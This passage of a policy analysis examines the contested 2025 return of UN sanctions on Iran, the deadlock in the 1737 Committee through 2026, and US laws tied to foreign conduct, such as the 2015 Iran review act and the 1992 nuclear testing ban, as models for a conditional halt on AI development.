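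On 9 September, in Cairo, Iran and the IAEA agreed on steps towards renewed inspections. Iran's charge of bad faith rests mainly on this agreement. Araghchi told the Council that Iran had met the European concern about inspections and that the E3 went ahead anyway. He also said he had reached an understanding with the French foreign minister two days before the final vote, and that American pressure had undone it. But according to UN Press' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*, France's ambassador said that eight days of talks, including with Iran's president, had produced no concrete steps on inspections or on the location of 450 kg of enriched uranium, which he called "a minimal demand".

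The published details of the Cairo agreement support the Europeans' case. Iran would first report on its uranium and then negotiate arrangements for inspecting the sites, apparently subject to approval by its Supreme National Security Council. It accepted no deadlines, and nobody could have checked its compliance before the thirty days ran out. Iran formally cancelled the agreement in November, after another critical vote by the IAEA board, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*. But Iran might have kept the agreement if the sanctions had stayed off, since Araghchi had warned in August that a snapback could undo the progress with inspectors.

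The bad-faith argument is weaker in law, because the Cairo agreement came twelve days after the notice. The agreement could show only that the E3 should have withdrawn their complaint, and under paragraph 13 that decision belonged to the notifying state. The E3 may have made withdrawal harder by each acting "individually" as a participant when they gave notice. On a natural reading, Iran then had to satisfy all three governments to stop the countdown.

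### The votes of 19 and 26 September

On 8 September South Korea, which held the Council's presidency, introduced the draft to continue sanctions relief, but it did not schedule a vote while the talks continued. The E3 and Araghchi spoke again on 17 September without a breakthrough, and the Council voted two days later. Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia supported the draft, which left it five votes short. Denmark, France, Greece, Panama, Sierra Leone, Slovenia, Somalia, the United Kingdom and the United States opposed it, and Guyana and South Korea abstained.

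Before the vote, Russia raised a point of order, arguing that the process had no legal, political or procedural grounds. It then voted for the draft, and its ambassador explained that Russia rejected the snapback but agreed that the old sanctions should stay lifted. Voting for the draft let Russia try to keep the sanctions off without accepting that the notice was valid.

On 26 September the Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month extension failed by the same 4 votes to 9, again with Guyana and South Korea abstaining. Several members that opposed it said they wanted an extension with conditions. Sierra Leone welcomed the Cairo agreement but objected that the draft contained no "concrete and timebound steps". Denmark also objected that the draft did not call for full cooperation with the IAEA. Guyana doubted that a technical extension would be enough to make progress. The sanctions were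 due back at 8 p.m. New York time the next day, according to Reuters' *Russian and Chinese push to delay return of Iran sanctions fails* (2025).

### Did the calendar force the notice?

The E3 openly tied their decision to the 18 October end date, writing in August that they could not let the Council's decisions on Iran lapse without a new agreement. Iran had been enriching uranium to 60 per cent for more than four years, so the evidence did not determine when they acted. Davenport thought the Europeans were in "a tough position" because Russia and China had not condemned Iran's safeguards violations and would probably have protected Iran from new sanctions once the clause expired.

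But the end date does not explain why the E3 acted in August. They could have waited until about 17 September and still had thirty days. The Arms Control Association reported that Jean-Noël Barrot, the French foreign minister, had already set a deadline of the end of August. That deadline fits the rotation of the Security Council's presidency better, because a notice given on 31 August would run out on 30 September, the day before Russia took over. Security Council Report describes this as the effect of the deadline, although the E3 did not cite it in their letters.

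Under the rules, a Russian president could not have stopped the snapback. If the E3 had sent the notice on 17 September, South Korea, as president, would still have had to submit a draft ten days later, and the sanctions would have returned even if Russia never called a vote. But two presidents had declined to act on the American notice in 2020, which gave the E3 a reason not to rely on the rules. The E3 gave up about twenty days of bargaining to finish in September and avoid the risk that Russia would do the same.

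The E3 also had an option besides giving notice or losing the clause at the end date. After Russia and China dropped the ban on Council discussion from their proposed extension, it would have kept the snapback available until April 2026. Alcaro argues that the E3 could have proposed a short extension on easier terms and that their refusal was "a deliberate one". He is right that they had a choice, but any extension needed nine votes and American consent. The United States dismissed the Russian and Chinese draft as "a hollow text" and, according to Security Council Report, had been expected to veto the earlier draft if it won enough support. Accepting the Russian and Chinese extension would also have given Iran six more months of relief while inspectors remained shut out of the bombed sites.

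### What changed between 2020 and 2025

| | 2020 | 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who gave notice | The United States, two years after leaving the deal | France, Germany and the United Kingdom, still participants |
| Earlier use of the dispute procedure | The E3's referral of January 2020 | The same referral, followed by several meetings |
| Position of the 15 Council members | 13 rejected the notice in writing | 9 voted against continuing relief, 4 for, 2 abstained |
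| Council president | Declined to submit a draft | Submitted a draft on day eleven |
| Votes on sanctions relief | None | Two, both lost by the supporters of relief |

Resolution 2231 had the same wording in 2020 and 2025. Iran's breaches were much worse in 2025, but paragraph 11 did not require proof of them in either year. The relevant differences were the standing of the states giving notice and their support in the Council.

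Under the reversed vote, that support was not legally necessary, but it helped in practice. South Korea treated the European letter as a notification, although it abstained on its own draft, so the question that had stopped the process in 2020 did not stop it again. The UN Secretariat, which had stayed out of the earlier dispute, notified member states on 28 September that the old resolutions applied again. The UN Secretary-General's *Implementation of Security Council resolution 2231 (2015)* (2025) records a letter from Iran objecting to this step.

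The United States lacked both standing and support in the Council, while the E3 had both, so the two cases do not show how much each factor mattered. The reversed vote was designed for a notice that comes from a state that is clearly a participant and that most of the Council opposes, but no such notice has been given.

Russia and China did not accept the majority's view. Russia's ambassador told the Council on 26 September 2025, "There has been no snapback and there will be no snapback." In 2020 the two countries had been among thirteen members that rejected a notice from a former participant. This time the notice they rejected came from three current participants, and only Algeria and Pakistan voted with them.

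## What a disputed restoration of sanctions has done since September 2025

The UN sanctions on Iran either came back on 27 September 2025 or ended for good on 18 October, depending on whether the European letter of 28 August was a valid notice. Resolution 2231 gives nobody the power to rule on that, so for more than a year some governments have treated the sanctions as restored and others have treated them as ended.

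### Two positions with no middle ground

Once a government has decided whether the letter was a valid notice, its position follows from the text of the resolution. The E3 and the United States consider the letter valid, so in their view the six old resolutions returned after thirty days and the October expiry never took effect. Britain's delegate said at a Council meeting in 2026 that Resolution 2231 itself "remains in force", according to UN Transcripts, a website of automatic transcripts.

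Russia, China and Iran hold that the E3's letter was not a valid notification, because the E3 had broken their own promises and skipped the dispute procedure. If so, the thirty days never began, the vote of 19 September had no effect, and the resolution expired on schedule.

| | E3 and United States | Russia, China and Iran |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The six resolutions of 2006 to 2010 | In force since 27 September 2025 | Ended permanently |
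| Resolution 2231 | In force, except the paragraphs that lifted sanctions | Expired on 18 October 2025 |
| The 1737 Committee | Exists again | No longer exists |
| Iran's place on the Council's agenda | Still there | Removed |
| Selling attack helicopters to Iran | Illegal | No UN ban |

China's delegate argued in June 2026 that the Council had never reached a consensus on whether the E3 could use the snapback. That is true, but the negotiators designed the clause to work without one. The argument is relevant only to the earlier question of whether the letter counted as a notice.

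### What the clause did not restore

A snapback revives the text of the old resolutions, but people still have to carry them out. The negotiators of 2015 prevented Russia or China from vetoing the return of sanctions, but left the existing rules in place for nearly every decision needed to run them afterwards.

All fifteen Council members sit on the 1737 Committee, which decides by consensus. As Sedehi explains, the chair proposes a decision, and it passes if no member objects within ten days. Even a member without a permanent seat can therefore block a decision. The committee also needs consensus to adopt a meeting's agenda.

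The 1737 Committee has had no chair of its own. The Council normally agrees each year on chairs for its committees, but in 2026 European members insisted that the list include the 1737 Committee, and Russia and China refused. By June the Council had not agreed on a chair for any committee, and each side was accusing the other of holding the Council hostage. In the meantime, whoever held the Council's monthly presidency acted as chair of the 1737 Committee. The delegate of the Democratic Republic of the Congo warned that this arrangement could not work in the long term, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Warned Iran Nuclear Stalemate Is Creating Oversight Vacuum*.

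Resolution 1929 had also created a panel of experts to investigate and report violations, and appointing its members requires consensus too. According to Security Council Report, China and Russia rejected the UN Secretariat's proposed candidates in April 2026. They also opposed an American request to update entries on the sanctions list. The list dates from before the nuclear deal, and if a company on it re-registered under a new name, the committee would be unable to add that name.

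The committee has done some work. The American delegate told the Council in March that it had approved requests for exemptions from the sanctions, according to UN Transcripts' *Non-proliferation* (2026). Russia and China may have let these through because an exemption loosens the sanctions. In June, Russia's delegate promised to block any committee decision "imposing restrictions on member states", so the committee may still be able to grant exemptions but not to tighten the sanctions.

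The American delegate also argued that Russia and China had shown that the committee existed by formally objecting to its quarterly report on 6 March. This argument is weak because, under the committee's rules, a decision passes if no member objects, so Russia and China had to object whether or not they thought the committee existed.

### Russia's complaint about the website

After the thirty days ran out, UN staff told member states that the sanctions applied again and restored the committee's web page and the list of sanctioned people and companies. Russia wrote to the Secretary-General, asking for the announcement to be removed. It argued that the Council had not agreed on the status of the sanctions, and that the Secretariat had violated Article 100 of the UN Charter, which forbids UN staff to take instructions from any government.

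In December, Rosemary DiCarlo, the UN's head of political affairs, told the Security Council that the sanctions had returned because it had not adopted a resolution within thirty days of the E3's letter. She added that several states rejected this (DiCarlo, 2025, *USG DiCarlo briefs Security Council on Iran sanctions snapback*).

Russia's charge under Article 100 looks weak because Russia has not shown that any government instructed the Secretariat. Its complaint about inconsistency is stronger, since António Guterres cited "uncertainty" in 2020 as a reason not to act on the American snapback, and in 2025 two permanent members again denied that the process had begun. The Secretariat could answer that in 2025 the Council's president accepted the letter as a notification and most members voted against continued sanctions relief.

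The Secretariat supported the Western position by restoring the page, but it could hardly have stayed neutral. Leaving the page alone would have supported the Russian position, much as its inaction in 2020 had favoured the opponents of the American claim. In March the French delegate cited the Secretariat's communications as confirmation that the resolutions were back.

France cited the IAEA in the same speech. According to Security Council Report, the agency's board had asked it on 20 November 2025 to report on Iran's compliance with "all relevant" Council resolutions, including the restored ones.

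### The meetings and the war

The Council first met on the subject on 23 December 2025. Slovenia, which held the presidency, had left the usual briefing on Resolution 2231 off the month's programme because members disagreed about holding it. Seven members, including Slovenia, then asked for it. Russia and China objected to the agenda but did not ask for a vote. Russia's ambassador, Vassily Nebenzia, complained that Slovenia had not found "the courage" to refuse the meeting, and argued that the European Union could no longer brief the Council as the deal's coordinator because the deal was defunct, according to Global Issues' *Security Council remains divided over Iran nuclear programme, sanctions stay in place* (2025).

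The dispute intensified in March, when the United States held the Council's presidency and scheduled the 1737 Committee's quarterly briefing. Russia and China responded by blocking the Council's whole programme for the month. The United States still called the meeting for 12 March, and Russia demanded a vote on the agenda. Eleven members voted to hold the meeting, Russia and China voted against, and Pakistan and Somalia abstained. The Council voted again on 9 June, under Colombia's presidency, with the same result.

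No permanent member can veto a procedural vote, so the majority won both times. The Western governments could hold a meeting about the committee whenever they wanted one, but they could not get the committee to work because a procedural vote could not appoint a chair or a panel.

By the March vote, Iran was at war. The United States and Israel had begun new strikes on 28 February, five months after the disputed return of sanctions. Iran attacked neighbouring states and effectively closed the Strait of Hormuz, through which much of the Gulf's oil passes. Washington and Tehran agreed a ceasefire on 7 April. On 17 June they concluded the Islamabad Memorandum of Understanding, which provided for Iran to dilute its enriched uranium on site under IAEA supervision, according to *USG DiCarlo urges constructive engagement towards peaceful resolution of Iran nuclear issue* (DiCarlo, 2026).

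The snapback came before the war, but the timing alone does not show that it caused the war. Israel and the United States had also bombed Iran in June 2025, when the UN sanctions were still lifted. Russia told the Council in March that Western governments had deliberately raised the stakes to prepare another attack. The American delegate told the same meeting that Iran had rejected diplomacy both before and after the snapback notice. Neither account establishes that the return of sanctions affected anyone's decision to fight.

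Security Council Report judged that the war made agreement on the committee harder. But the Council could act on Iran when Russia and China chose not to block it. On 11 March, the day before the procedural vote, the Council condemned Iran's strikes on its neighbours by 13 votes to none, with both countries abstaining.

### The referral and the veto

In June 2026 the IAEA's board demanded urgent access to Iran's nuclear sites but did not refer the country to the UN Security Council, according to the Associated Press' *UN nuclear watchdog board demands urgent Iran cooperation* (2026). On 9 September the board referred Iran to the Council for the first time in 20 years, according to Kossaify's *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council* (2026). Western members of the Council tried to use the referral to revive its sanctions committee, and Russia and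 China opposed them the next day.

The committee has no fixed term, so nobody can end it with a veto, but the Council had to renew the panel's mandate by 26 September or it would lapse. On 17 September the United States put a renewal to the vote, and Russia and China vetoed it. Eleven members voted in favour, and Pakistan and Somalia abstained again. *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran* (Nichols, 2026) reports that the Council had gone the whole year without a panel because members could not agree on whom to appoint. The vetoes ended the mandate of a panel with no experts, so the practical loss was small. But any new panel now needs another resolution, which Russia or China can also veto.

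The British ambassador, Sarah MacIntosh, told the General Assembly two weeks later that the vetoes had ended the panel but that the sanctions remained "binding on every Member State" (Newsroom America's *UK Says UN Sanctions on Iran Remain in Force* (2026)).

Russia had done something similar in 2024, when it vetoed the renewal of the panel that monitored sanctions on North Korea, according to The Citizen's *UN faces contentious Iran nuclear vote ahead of General Assembly*. Eleven governments, including the United States, responded by setting up their own monitoring team outside the UN. On 1 October 2026 Massoud reported that the United States was pushing for a new multilateral body to monitor the sanctions on Iran. A body outside the Council could publish evidence about ships, companies and arms deals without Russian or Chinese consent. But it could not add names to the UN list, and governments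 that doubt the sanctions would have an easy reason to discount findings from the states that imposed them.

Liberia had proposed a different substitute in June, under which the UN Secretariat would report to the Council until members settled the dispute. Russia would probably object to that too, since it said at the same meeting that the Secretariat had no mandate to revive the panel.

### Who applies the sanctions

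The governments that had wanted the sanctions back applied them quickly, and so did a few others. Within a week the European Union had restored the measures it lifted under the deal, and Japan and Turkey had moved to freeze the assets of listed Iranians and Iranian organisations. In March 2026 the French delegate told the Council that states from several regions had begun sending the committee requests and notifications about exemptions, but did not name the states. Such requests are better evidence than a speech of support that a government accepts the sanctions, because a government that thought they had ended would have no reason to ask for an exemption.

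In June eight governments jointly urged every UN member to implement the sanctions in full. Arab News' *Arab, Western powers sound alarm over Iran nuclear stockpile* (2026) lists them as France, Britain, the United States, Denmark, Greece, Latvia, Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates. The two Gulf states' signatures are notable, especially that of the Emirates, which has long been a trading hub for Iran. But Iran had been attacking both countries with missiles and drones, which may explain their signatures better than any duty they felt under Resolution 2231.

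Iran's oil exports are a poor measure of the snapback's effect. The six UN resolutions never banned buying Iranian crude. The oil embargoes were American and European, and China, by far the largest buyer, does not accept that the UN sanctions returned. A sharp fall in exports in 2026 would also be hard to attribute to the sanctions, because Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz and the United States then blockaded Iranian ports.

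Arms sales are a fairer test, since the restored resolutions do restrict them. In March the American delegate accused Russia of supplying Iran with attack helicopters earlier that year, in violation of Resolution 1929. The delegate also made older charges in the same speech, including that Russia had been buying Iranian drones since 2022. If the helicopter accusation is correct, the embargo did not deter the most important supplier, though Russia's legal position is that no embargo was in force. The panel would have been responsible for investigating such a claim, but none was in place, so the Council heard it only from the United States, which was at war with Iran.

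The UN has little information of its own. DiCarlo told the Council in December 2025 that the Secretariat had received no allegations that anyone had broken Resolution 2231's restrictions on nuclear transfers during the previous six months. States may have been complying, or breaches may have gone unreported.

### Inspectors and the threat to leave the treaty

Inspectors know less about Iran's programme than they did when the E3 gave notice. After the June 2025 attacks, the IAEA required Iran to submit a special report on the bombed sites and their nuclear material, but Iran never delivered it. In July 2026 DiCarlo told the Council that, by the IAEA's latest account, the agency had carried out no inspections on the ground under Iran's safeguards agreement. The agency had also lost continuity of knowledge at every declared nuclear facility and judged the loss irreversible.

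In October the head of the IAEA, Rafael Grossi, urged Iran at a Council meeting to grant inspectors immediate access. They had not entered the key sites since June 2025, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). On 19 November Iran again refused unlimited inspections. State broadcaster Press TV reported in *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) that Iran's ambassador to the agency, Reza Najafi, said blaming Iran for the disruption meant blaming the victim.

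The bombing explains much more of this than the snapback does, because the inspectors had lost access to those sites two months before the European notice. The snapback may still have led Iran to abandon its Cairo agreement with the IAEA on renewed inspections. Iran did so on the day the IAEA's board asked for reports on the restored resolutions, but by then Iran had already failed to provide the special report.

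Before the sanctions returned, Iranian officials warned that Iran might leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty (Security Council Report, 2025). Iran had not left by October 2026, when Grossi still described giving inspectors access as its legal obligation. After the September referral, Iran warned that the board was helping to bring about the "ultimate collapse" of the non-proliferation system (Press TV's *Iran slams IAEA resolution, warns it facilitates ‘ultimate collapse’ of non-proliferation regime* (2026)). Staying in the treaty has had few drawbacks for Iran so far. It keeps its claim to peaceful nuclear energy and avoids giving its enemies another argument for an attack, while inspectors remain shut out of the places they most want to see.

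### Did the clause work?

The case for the clause is that Russia and China would almost certainly have vetoed new sanctions. If the E3 had let the clause expire, the IAEA board would still have referred Iran to the Council in September 2026, much as it did before the first sanctions twenty years earlier, but the Western members would have needed a new resolution to impose anything. Russia and China vetoed even the renewal of an empty panel that month. Because of the snapback, most Council members, the UN Secretariat and the IAEA treat the old measures as law, and Russia and China could not prevent this despite their strong opposition.

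The E3 also gained a say over any settlement. According to Security Council Report, the most lasting solution would be an agreement between Iran and the United States that the Council endorses and that lifts the sanctions again. France and Britain could each veto that endorsement, even though they are not the ones negotiating with Iran. Russia and China would be voting to lift sanctions that they say do not exist. Russia was in a similarly odd position in September 2025, when it voted to continue sanctions relief.

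Others judged the clause by its enforcement. In late September 2025, Behnam Ben Taleblu of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies told RFE/RL (2025) that the test of success would be whether Washington and the Europeans could re-create the panel of experts. They could not, so the snapback has failed by that standard.

Part of this failure comes from the drafting. The negotiators could also have applied the reversed vote to the panel, so that its mandate continued unless the Council voted to end it, and let the Secretary-General appoint its members. The Council would then probably have had independent reports on the helicopters and many other matters. But better drafting would not have made Russia stop selling arms or China enforce restrictions it considers void. Although the clause took away their power to block the sanctions, enforcement still depended on their cooperation.

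The legal status of the sanctions probably matters most to governments and banks that have no strong view of their own. The United States and the EU could have penalised Iran without the UN, and Russia and China would not have done so either way. A country without a firm position may comply if it believes the Council has bound it. The dispute weakens the sanctions because, as Sedehi points out, such a country can cite the disagreement among the permanent members as a reason to do nothing.

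## American laws that depend on a foreign state's conduct

Russia and China can ignore the UN sanctions on Iran because nobody can make them comply. But a law halting AI development would be a national law, and a legislature can bind its own country's officials and companies, choose who applies the law and fund its enforcement. The United States has already passed laws on nuclear policy that depend on what another country does. The Iran Nuclear Agreement Review Act of 2015 gave Congress a quick way to restore American sanctions if the president stopped certifying the Iran deal. A 1992 law forbids American nuclear tests unless a foreign state conducts one.

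### A certificate every ninety days

Congress passed the *Iran Nuclear Agreement Review Act of 2015* that May, two months before negotiators concluded the JCPOA. The act required the president to decide, at least once every 90 days, whether he could certify all of the following to Congress.

| Statement to certify | What it depends on |
| --- | --- |
| Iran is "transparently, verifiably, and fully implementing" the deal | Iran's conduct |
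| Iran has committed no material breach, or has cured it | Iran's conduct |
| Iran has done nothing, openly or covertly, that could significantly advance a nuclear weapons programme | Iran's conduct |
| Suspending the sanctions is "appropriate and proportionate" to Iran's steps to end its illicit nuclear programme, and vital to US national security | The president's opinion of the bargain |

If 90 days passed without a certificate from the president, Congress could use a fast procedure to restore the sanctions. The president did not have to accuse Iran of anything, because not certifying had the same effect as refusing to. But the sanctions would return only if Congress passed a bill, which the president could veto.

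A finding that Iran had broken the deal opened the same procedure. The president had ten days to pass credible information about a potentially significant breach to Congress, and another 30 to decide whether it was a "material breach". Congress defined that term, whereas the Security Council left "significant non-performance" undefined. A breach was material if it substantially helped Iran's nuclear programme, shortened the time Iran needed to get a weapon, or undermined the purposes of the deal. The president also had to report lesser violations, called "noncompliance", but these did not amount to a finding of breach.

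Congress gave the IAEA no formal part in any of this, so the president could certify or refuse whatever the inspectors reported.

The fast procedure mattered most in the Senate, where a minority can usually block a bill unless 60 of the 100 senators vote to end debate. The act capped debate at ten hours, so a simple majority could pass the bill. In exchange, only the majority and minority leaders (or, in the Senate, someone they chose) could introduce the bill, and they had to do so within 60 days. The act also supplied the bill's wording, with a blank for the names of the sanctions laws, and senators could not amend it.

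### The refusal of October 2017

President Trump reluctantly gave the certificate twice in 2017. By October, according to *Trump Disavows Nuclear Deal, but Doesn’t Scrap It* (2017), officials had concluded that he could not bring himself to do it every 90 days, even though nuclear inspectors and American intelligence agencies judged that Iran was complying. The officials looked for a way to express his disapproval without making the United States the first country to violate the deal.

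On 13 October Trump announced that he "cannot and will not make this certification". According to *Strengthening the JCPOA*, from the US government broadcaster VOA, his stated reason was that Iran's benefits under the deal were not "proportionate" to the measures it had taken. That reason came from the only part of the certificate that did not depend on Iran's conduct.

The administration could have argued that Iran was cheating. Trump said in the speech that Iran had committed "multiple violations". Asked in an interview whether Iran was in technical compliance or had committed violations, Secretary of State Rex Tillerson replied that "the answer is really both" and mentioned technical violations such as holding too much heavy water (reproduced in USIP's *Trump Speech on Iran*). On a strict reading, a country that has exceeded a limit is not "fully implementing" the deal. But that argument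 would have put the president in conflict with the inspectors, and the other participants would have asked for his evidence, whereas he could call the bargain disproportionate without any evidence of a breach.

So a law meant to monitor Iran's compliance was triggered when Iran was, by most accounts, complying. Congress had combined questions about Iran's behaviour with a question about the merits of the deal, and a "no" to either had the same legal effect. The 90-day cycle made this worse for a president who had campaigned against the deal, because he had to endorse it four times a year.

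The United States remained in the JCPOA after the president's refusal to certify. Skadden's *President Trump 'Decertifies' the JCPOA, but the US Remains a Party* (2017) explains that certification was a domestic matter between the president and Congress, and that sanctions relief would continue until one of them took further action.

### Why Congress let the deadline pass

The sixty days ran out in mid-December, and no leader of either party had introduced the bill. Democrats thought the deal was working, but the Republicans' inaction is more surprising, since they controlled both chambers and had criticised the deal from the start. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Iran Deal Saga Continues* notes that Republican leaders were busy with a tax bill, and that no other member could use the fast procedure without them. Al-Monitor (2017) reported that European diplomats had also been lobbying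 Congress to hold off.

The wording of the bill was probably an obstacle too. It could only restore sanctions lifted under the deal, which would have broken the main American promise while Iran was keeping most of its commitments. Republican Senators Bob Corker and Tom Cotton were instead drafting a law with new "triggers" that could reimpose the sanctions later, but The Washington Times (2017) reported that the plan had "gone nowhere". Their draft did not match the prescribed text, so it could not use the fast procedure and needed Democratic votes in the Senate. Democrats refused to support it, and the Europeans warned that parts of it would violate the JCPOA.

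After Congress let the deadline pass, Trump had to decide in mid-January whether to keep waiving the old sanctions. Because the president controlled the waivers, the fast procedure added little. A president who wanted the sanctions back could stop renewing the waivers, and one who wanted to keep them off could veto the bill, which Congress could then override only with two thirds of each chamber. The bill's main additional effect would have been to prohibit further waivers, including by later presidents. Trump restored the sanctions himself when he left the deal in May 2018, without a finding against Iran or a vote in Congress.

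### The 1992 limit on nuclear testing

In section 507 of Public Law 102-377, which President George H. W. Bush signed in 1992, Congress banned underground tests of American nuclear weapons after 30 September 1996 "unless a foreign state conducts a nuclear test after this date". If one does, the prohibition "is lifted". A 1963 treaty already barred the United States from testing in the atmosphere, in space or under water.

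The sentence is still in force, although Congress has moved it twice. In 2003 it became section 2530 of title 50 of the US Code, where many articles still cite it. In December 2025 Congress repealed that section and put the same words in section 6121 of title 10, *Testing of nuclear weapons* (2025).

The move caused some confusion. While the bill was before the Senate, The Washington Times (2025) reported that it would end the American moratorium and authorise the Pentagon to resume underground tests. But the provision the newspaper quoted, including any permission to test that it contained, had been law for 33 years.

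### How India lifted an American ban

India carried out five underground tests on 11 and 13 May 1998. Pakistan then claimed five on 28 May and one more on 30 May, according to *India-Pakistan Nuclear Tests and U.S. Response* (Cronin, 1998). On a plain reading, the American ban ended with India's first test, less than twenty months after it began.

That result was odd, because the Indian tests were aimed at Pakistan and China and gave the United States no obvious military reason to test its own weapons. Congress had not limited the condition to Russia, China, or countries that threatened the United States, so any foreign state could lift the ban by testing, whatever its reasons.

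Congress also did not specify who would decide whether a test had taken place. It did not require a presidential finding, a report from the intelligence agencies or a vote. This did no harm in 1998, because India and Pakistan announced their tests. But if the first foreign test after 1996 had been secret, a president could have declared the ban lifted on evidence that nobody else had seen, and the law would have offered no way to challenge the claim outside court.

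The section also does not define "nuclear test" or set a minimum explosive yield for one. Weapons scientists distinguish between subcritical experiments, in which any chain reaction dies out, and supercritical ones, in which it grows by itself, if only for an instant. The United States conducts subcritical experiments but regards even the smallest supercritical test as a violation of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT), the 1996 agreement to ban all nuclear explosions. Russia and China may think that some very small supercritical experiments are allowed, according to a National Academies study cited in the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2025). The United States might therefore regard an experiment with the force of a few kilograms of explosive as a nuclear test, while Russia considers it permitted research.

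Finally, nothing in the law restores the ban once a foreign test has lifted it. India and Pakistan have declared no tests since 1998, but this did not bring the ban back. North Korea's six tests between 2006 and 2017 did not lift the ban because it had already ended.

The plain reading, that the ban ended in 1998, is stronger than the argument that Congress renewed it in December 2025. An opponent of testing could argue that Congress must have renewed the ban, because otherwise it re-enacted a sentence that forbids nothing, and courts try to avoid reading laws that way. On this view, only a new foreign test would lift the ban. But the date in the sentence is still 30 September 1996, and India, Pakistan and North Korea all tested after it. Congress was also moving a large body of nuclear weapons law into title 10 at the time, and seems to have copied this part without reopening the question.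 A savings provision in U.S. Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) preserves earlier orders and determinations by energy officials, but it does not help either side much because the 1992 law never required a determination. Congress could have removed the doubt by changing the date.

### Why the United States still did not test

The tests of 1998 also set off a much older American law. The Glenn amendment, adopted in 1977, cut off foreign aid to any state outside the five recognised nuclear powers that exploded a nuclear device. President Bill Clinton imposed its sanctions on India on 13 May, two days after the first test, and on Pakistan on 30 May, as Arms Control Association's *Confrontation and Retreat* (2000) records. That law required the government to do something, and the government did it within days. (It had no way back either. Congress had made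 no provision for ending or suspending the sanctions, and soon had to pass an exemption to protect farm exports, according to Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Sanctions*.)

The testing law only removed a legal obstacle to American nuclear tests, and no president has yet used that freedom to conduct one. Clinton had signed the CTBT and continued to support it after India's tests. The Senate rejected the treaty in October 1999 by 51 votes to 48, which left the United States with neither a treaty in force nor, on a plain reading of the law, a statutory ban. Even so, successive presidents maintained a voluntary moratorium, and the first Trump administration reaffirmed it in 2018.

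The main reason is that testing would probably have helped other countries more than the United States. The United States has carried out 1,054 nuclear tests, more than half the world total, and has better computers for using the results. Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, argued in November 2025 that new American tests would let Russia and China resume testing and catch up. The experts interviewed in *Experts* (Losey, 2025) agreed that other countries would test if the United States did, and would learn from the results. American scientists also maintain the existing weapons with simulations and subcritical experiments. In 2024 the head of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the warheads, said there were "no technical reasons" to test.

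Some former officials disagree. One argued in 2024 that the United States should test new weapons to stay ahead of Russia and China combined, and officials who discussed a test in 2020 thought it might give the country leverage in arms talks. No president acted on these arguments, although the law did not prevent a test.

The government estimates that it would take 24 to 36 months to carry out a nuclear test after a president decided to resume testing. According to a 2012 National Academies study, safety and environmental rules account for more of the delay than technical preparation does. A president could shorten the delay by declaring a national emergency and waiving those rules. Without a waiver, an order given in October 2025 would lead to a test in late 2027 at the earliest.

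This delay and the lack of interest in testing explain why lifting the ban in 1998 did so little damage. Lifting a halt on AI development might do more damage, because companies might be eager to restart and already have the equipment they need.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Introducing Certification of Technical Necessity for Resumption of Nuclear Explosive Testing* proposes that Congress amend the law to check the president's power to order a test, so that any future test has a technical rather than a political purpose. Under the present wording, a foreign test removes the prohibition whether or not the United States needs to test.

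### "On an equal basis"

In late October 2025 Trump announced that, because of other countries' testing programmes, he had instructed the Department of War to "start testing our Nuclear Weapons on an equal basis". The order was unclear, and listeners disagreed about whether he meant explosive tests or missile tests. *A Return to Nuclear Testing* (Lewis and Stein, 2025) points out that the Department of Energy, not the Department of War, tests nuclear weapons, and that its tests normally stop short of an explosion. Asked in a television interview about underground detonations, Trump replied that the United States would test "like other countries do, yes".

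President Trump's officials disagreed about whether Russia and China had tested nuclear weapons. John Ratcliffe, the CIA director, wrote that both had. Vice Admiral Richard Correll, who was about to take charge of American nuclear forces, told a Senate hearing that neither had conducted a nuclear "explosive" test. They may have been using different definitions, since a very small supercritical experiment counts as a test under the American standard but hardly looks like an explosion. The 1992 law has the same ambiguity.

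The administration explained the phrase "on an equal basis" on 6 February 2026, the day after the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals expired. Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that it referred to Russian and Chinese tests that broke those countries' own moratoria (DiNanno, 2026, *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation*). He repeated an earlier American finding that Russia had conducted supercritical tests. He then made a new and more specific accusation, that China had carried out a nuclear explosive test on 22 June 2020, had hidden it from seismic monitors, and had prepared for tests with yields in the hundreds of tons.

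China denied the American claim that it had conducted a nuclear test. Russia also denies testing, and President Vladimir Putin said in October 2025 that Russia would respond in kind if others tested. *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* (2026), from the Polish research institute PISM, noted that no other government had confirmed the American claim, but that it fitted earlier speculation by independent experts.

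DiNanno did not mention the 1992 law. If India's tests lifted its ban in 1998, Trump's authority to test does not depend on anything that happened in China in 2020. The accusation is still politically useful, because it lets the administration present an American test as a response. DiNanno made it in a speech that also announced "the end of U.S. unilateral restraint", so his government had an interest in being believed.

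### Why small explosions are hard to prove

The CTBTO in Vienna, which monitors the test ban, runs more than 300 stations around the world that detect vibrations in the ground, sound waves in the oceans and the air, and radioactive particles and gases. The network detected all six North Korean tests. On the day of DiNanno's speech, the CTBTO's head, Robert Floyd, said that the network had detected nothing on 22 June 2020 consistent with a nuclear weapon test, according to JIIA's *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (2026). A Chinese ambassador quickly cited his statement to rebut the American claim, in remarks published by the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026).

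Eleven days later Floyd gave more detail, which was less helpful to China. The stations had recorded two very small seismic events that morning, 12 seconds apart. Floyd (2026) explained that the network can identify nuclear explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, around 3 per cent of the force of the Hiroshima bomb. Both events were "far below that level", and the data alone could not show what had caused them. For events this small, the network's failure to find evidence of a test does little to show that there was no test. In October 2025, before the accusation, Floyd had said that his system "can and will detect any nuclear weapon test explosion anywhere on the planet", but the 500-tonne threshold he gave later is a safer guide to what it can detect.

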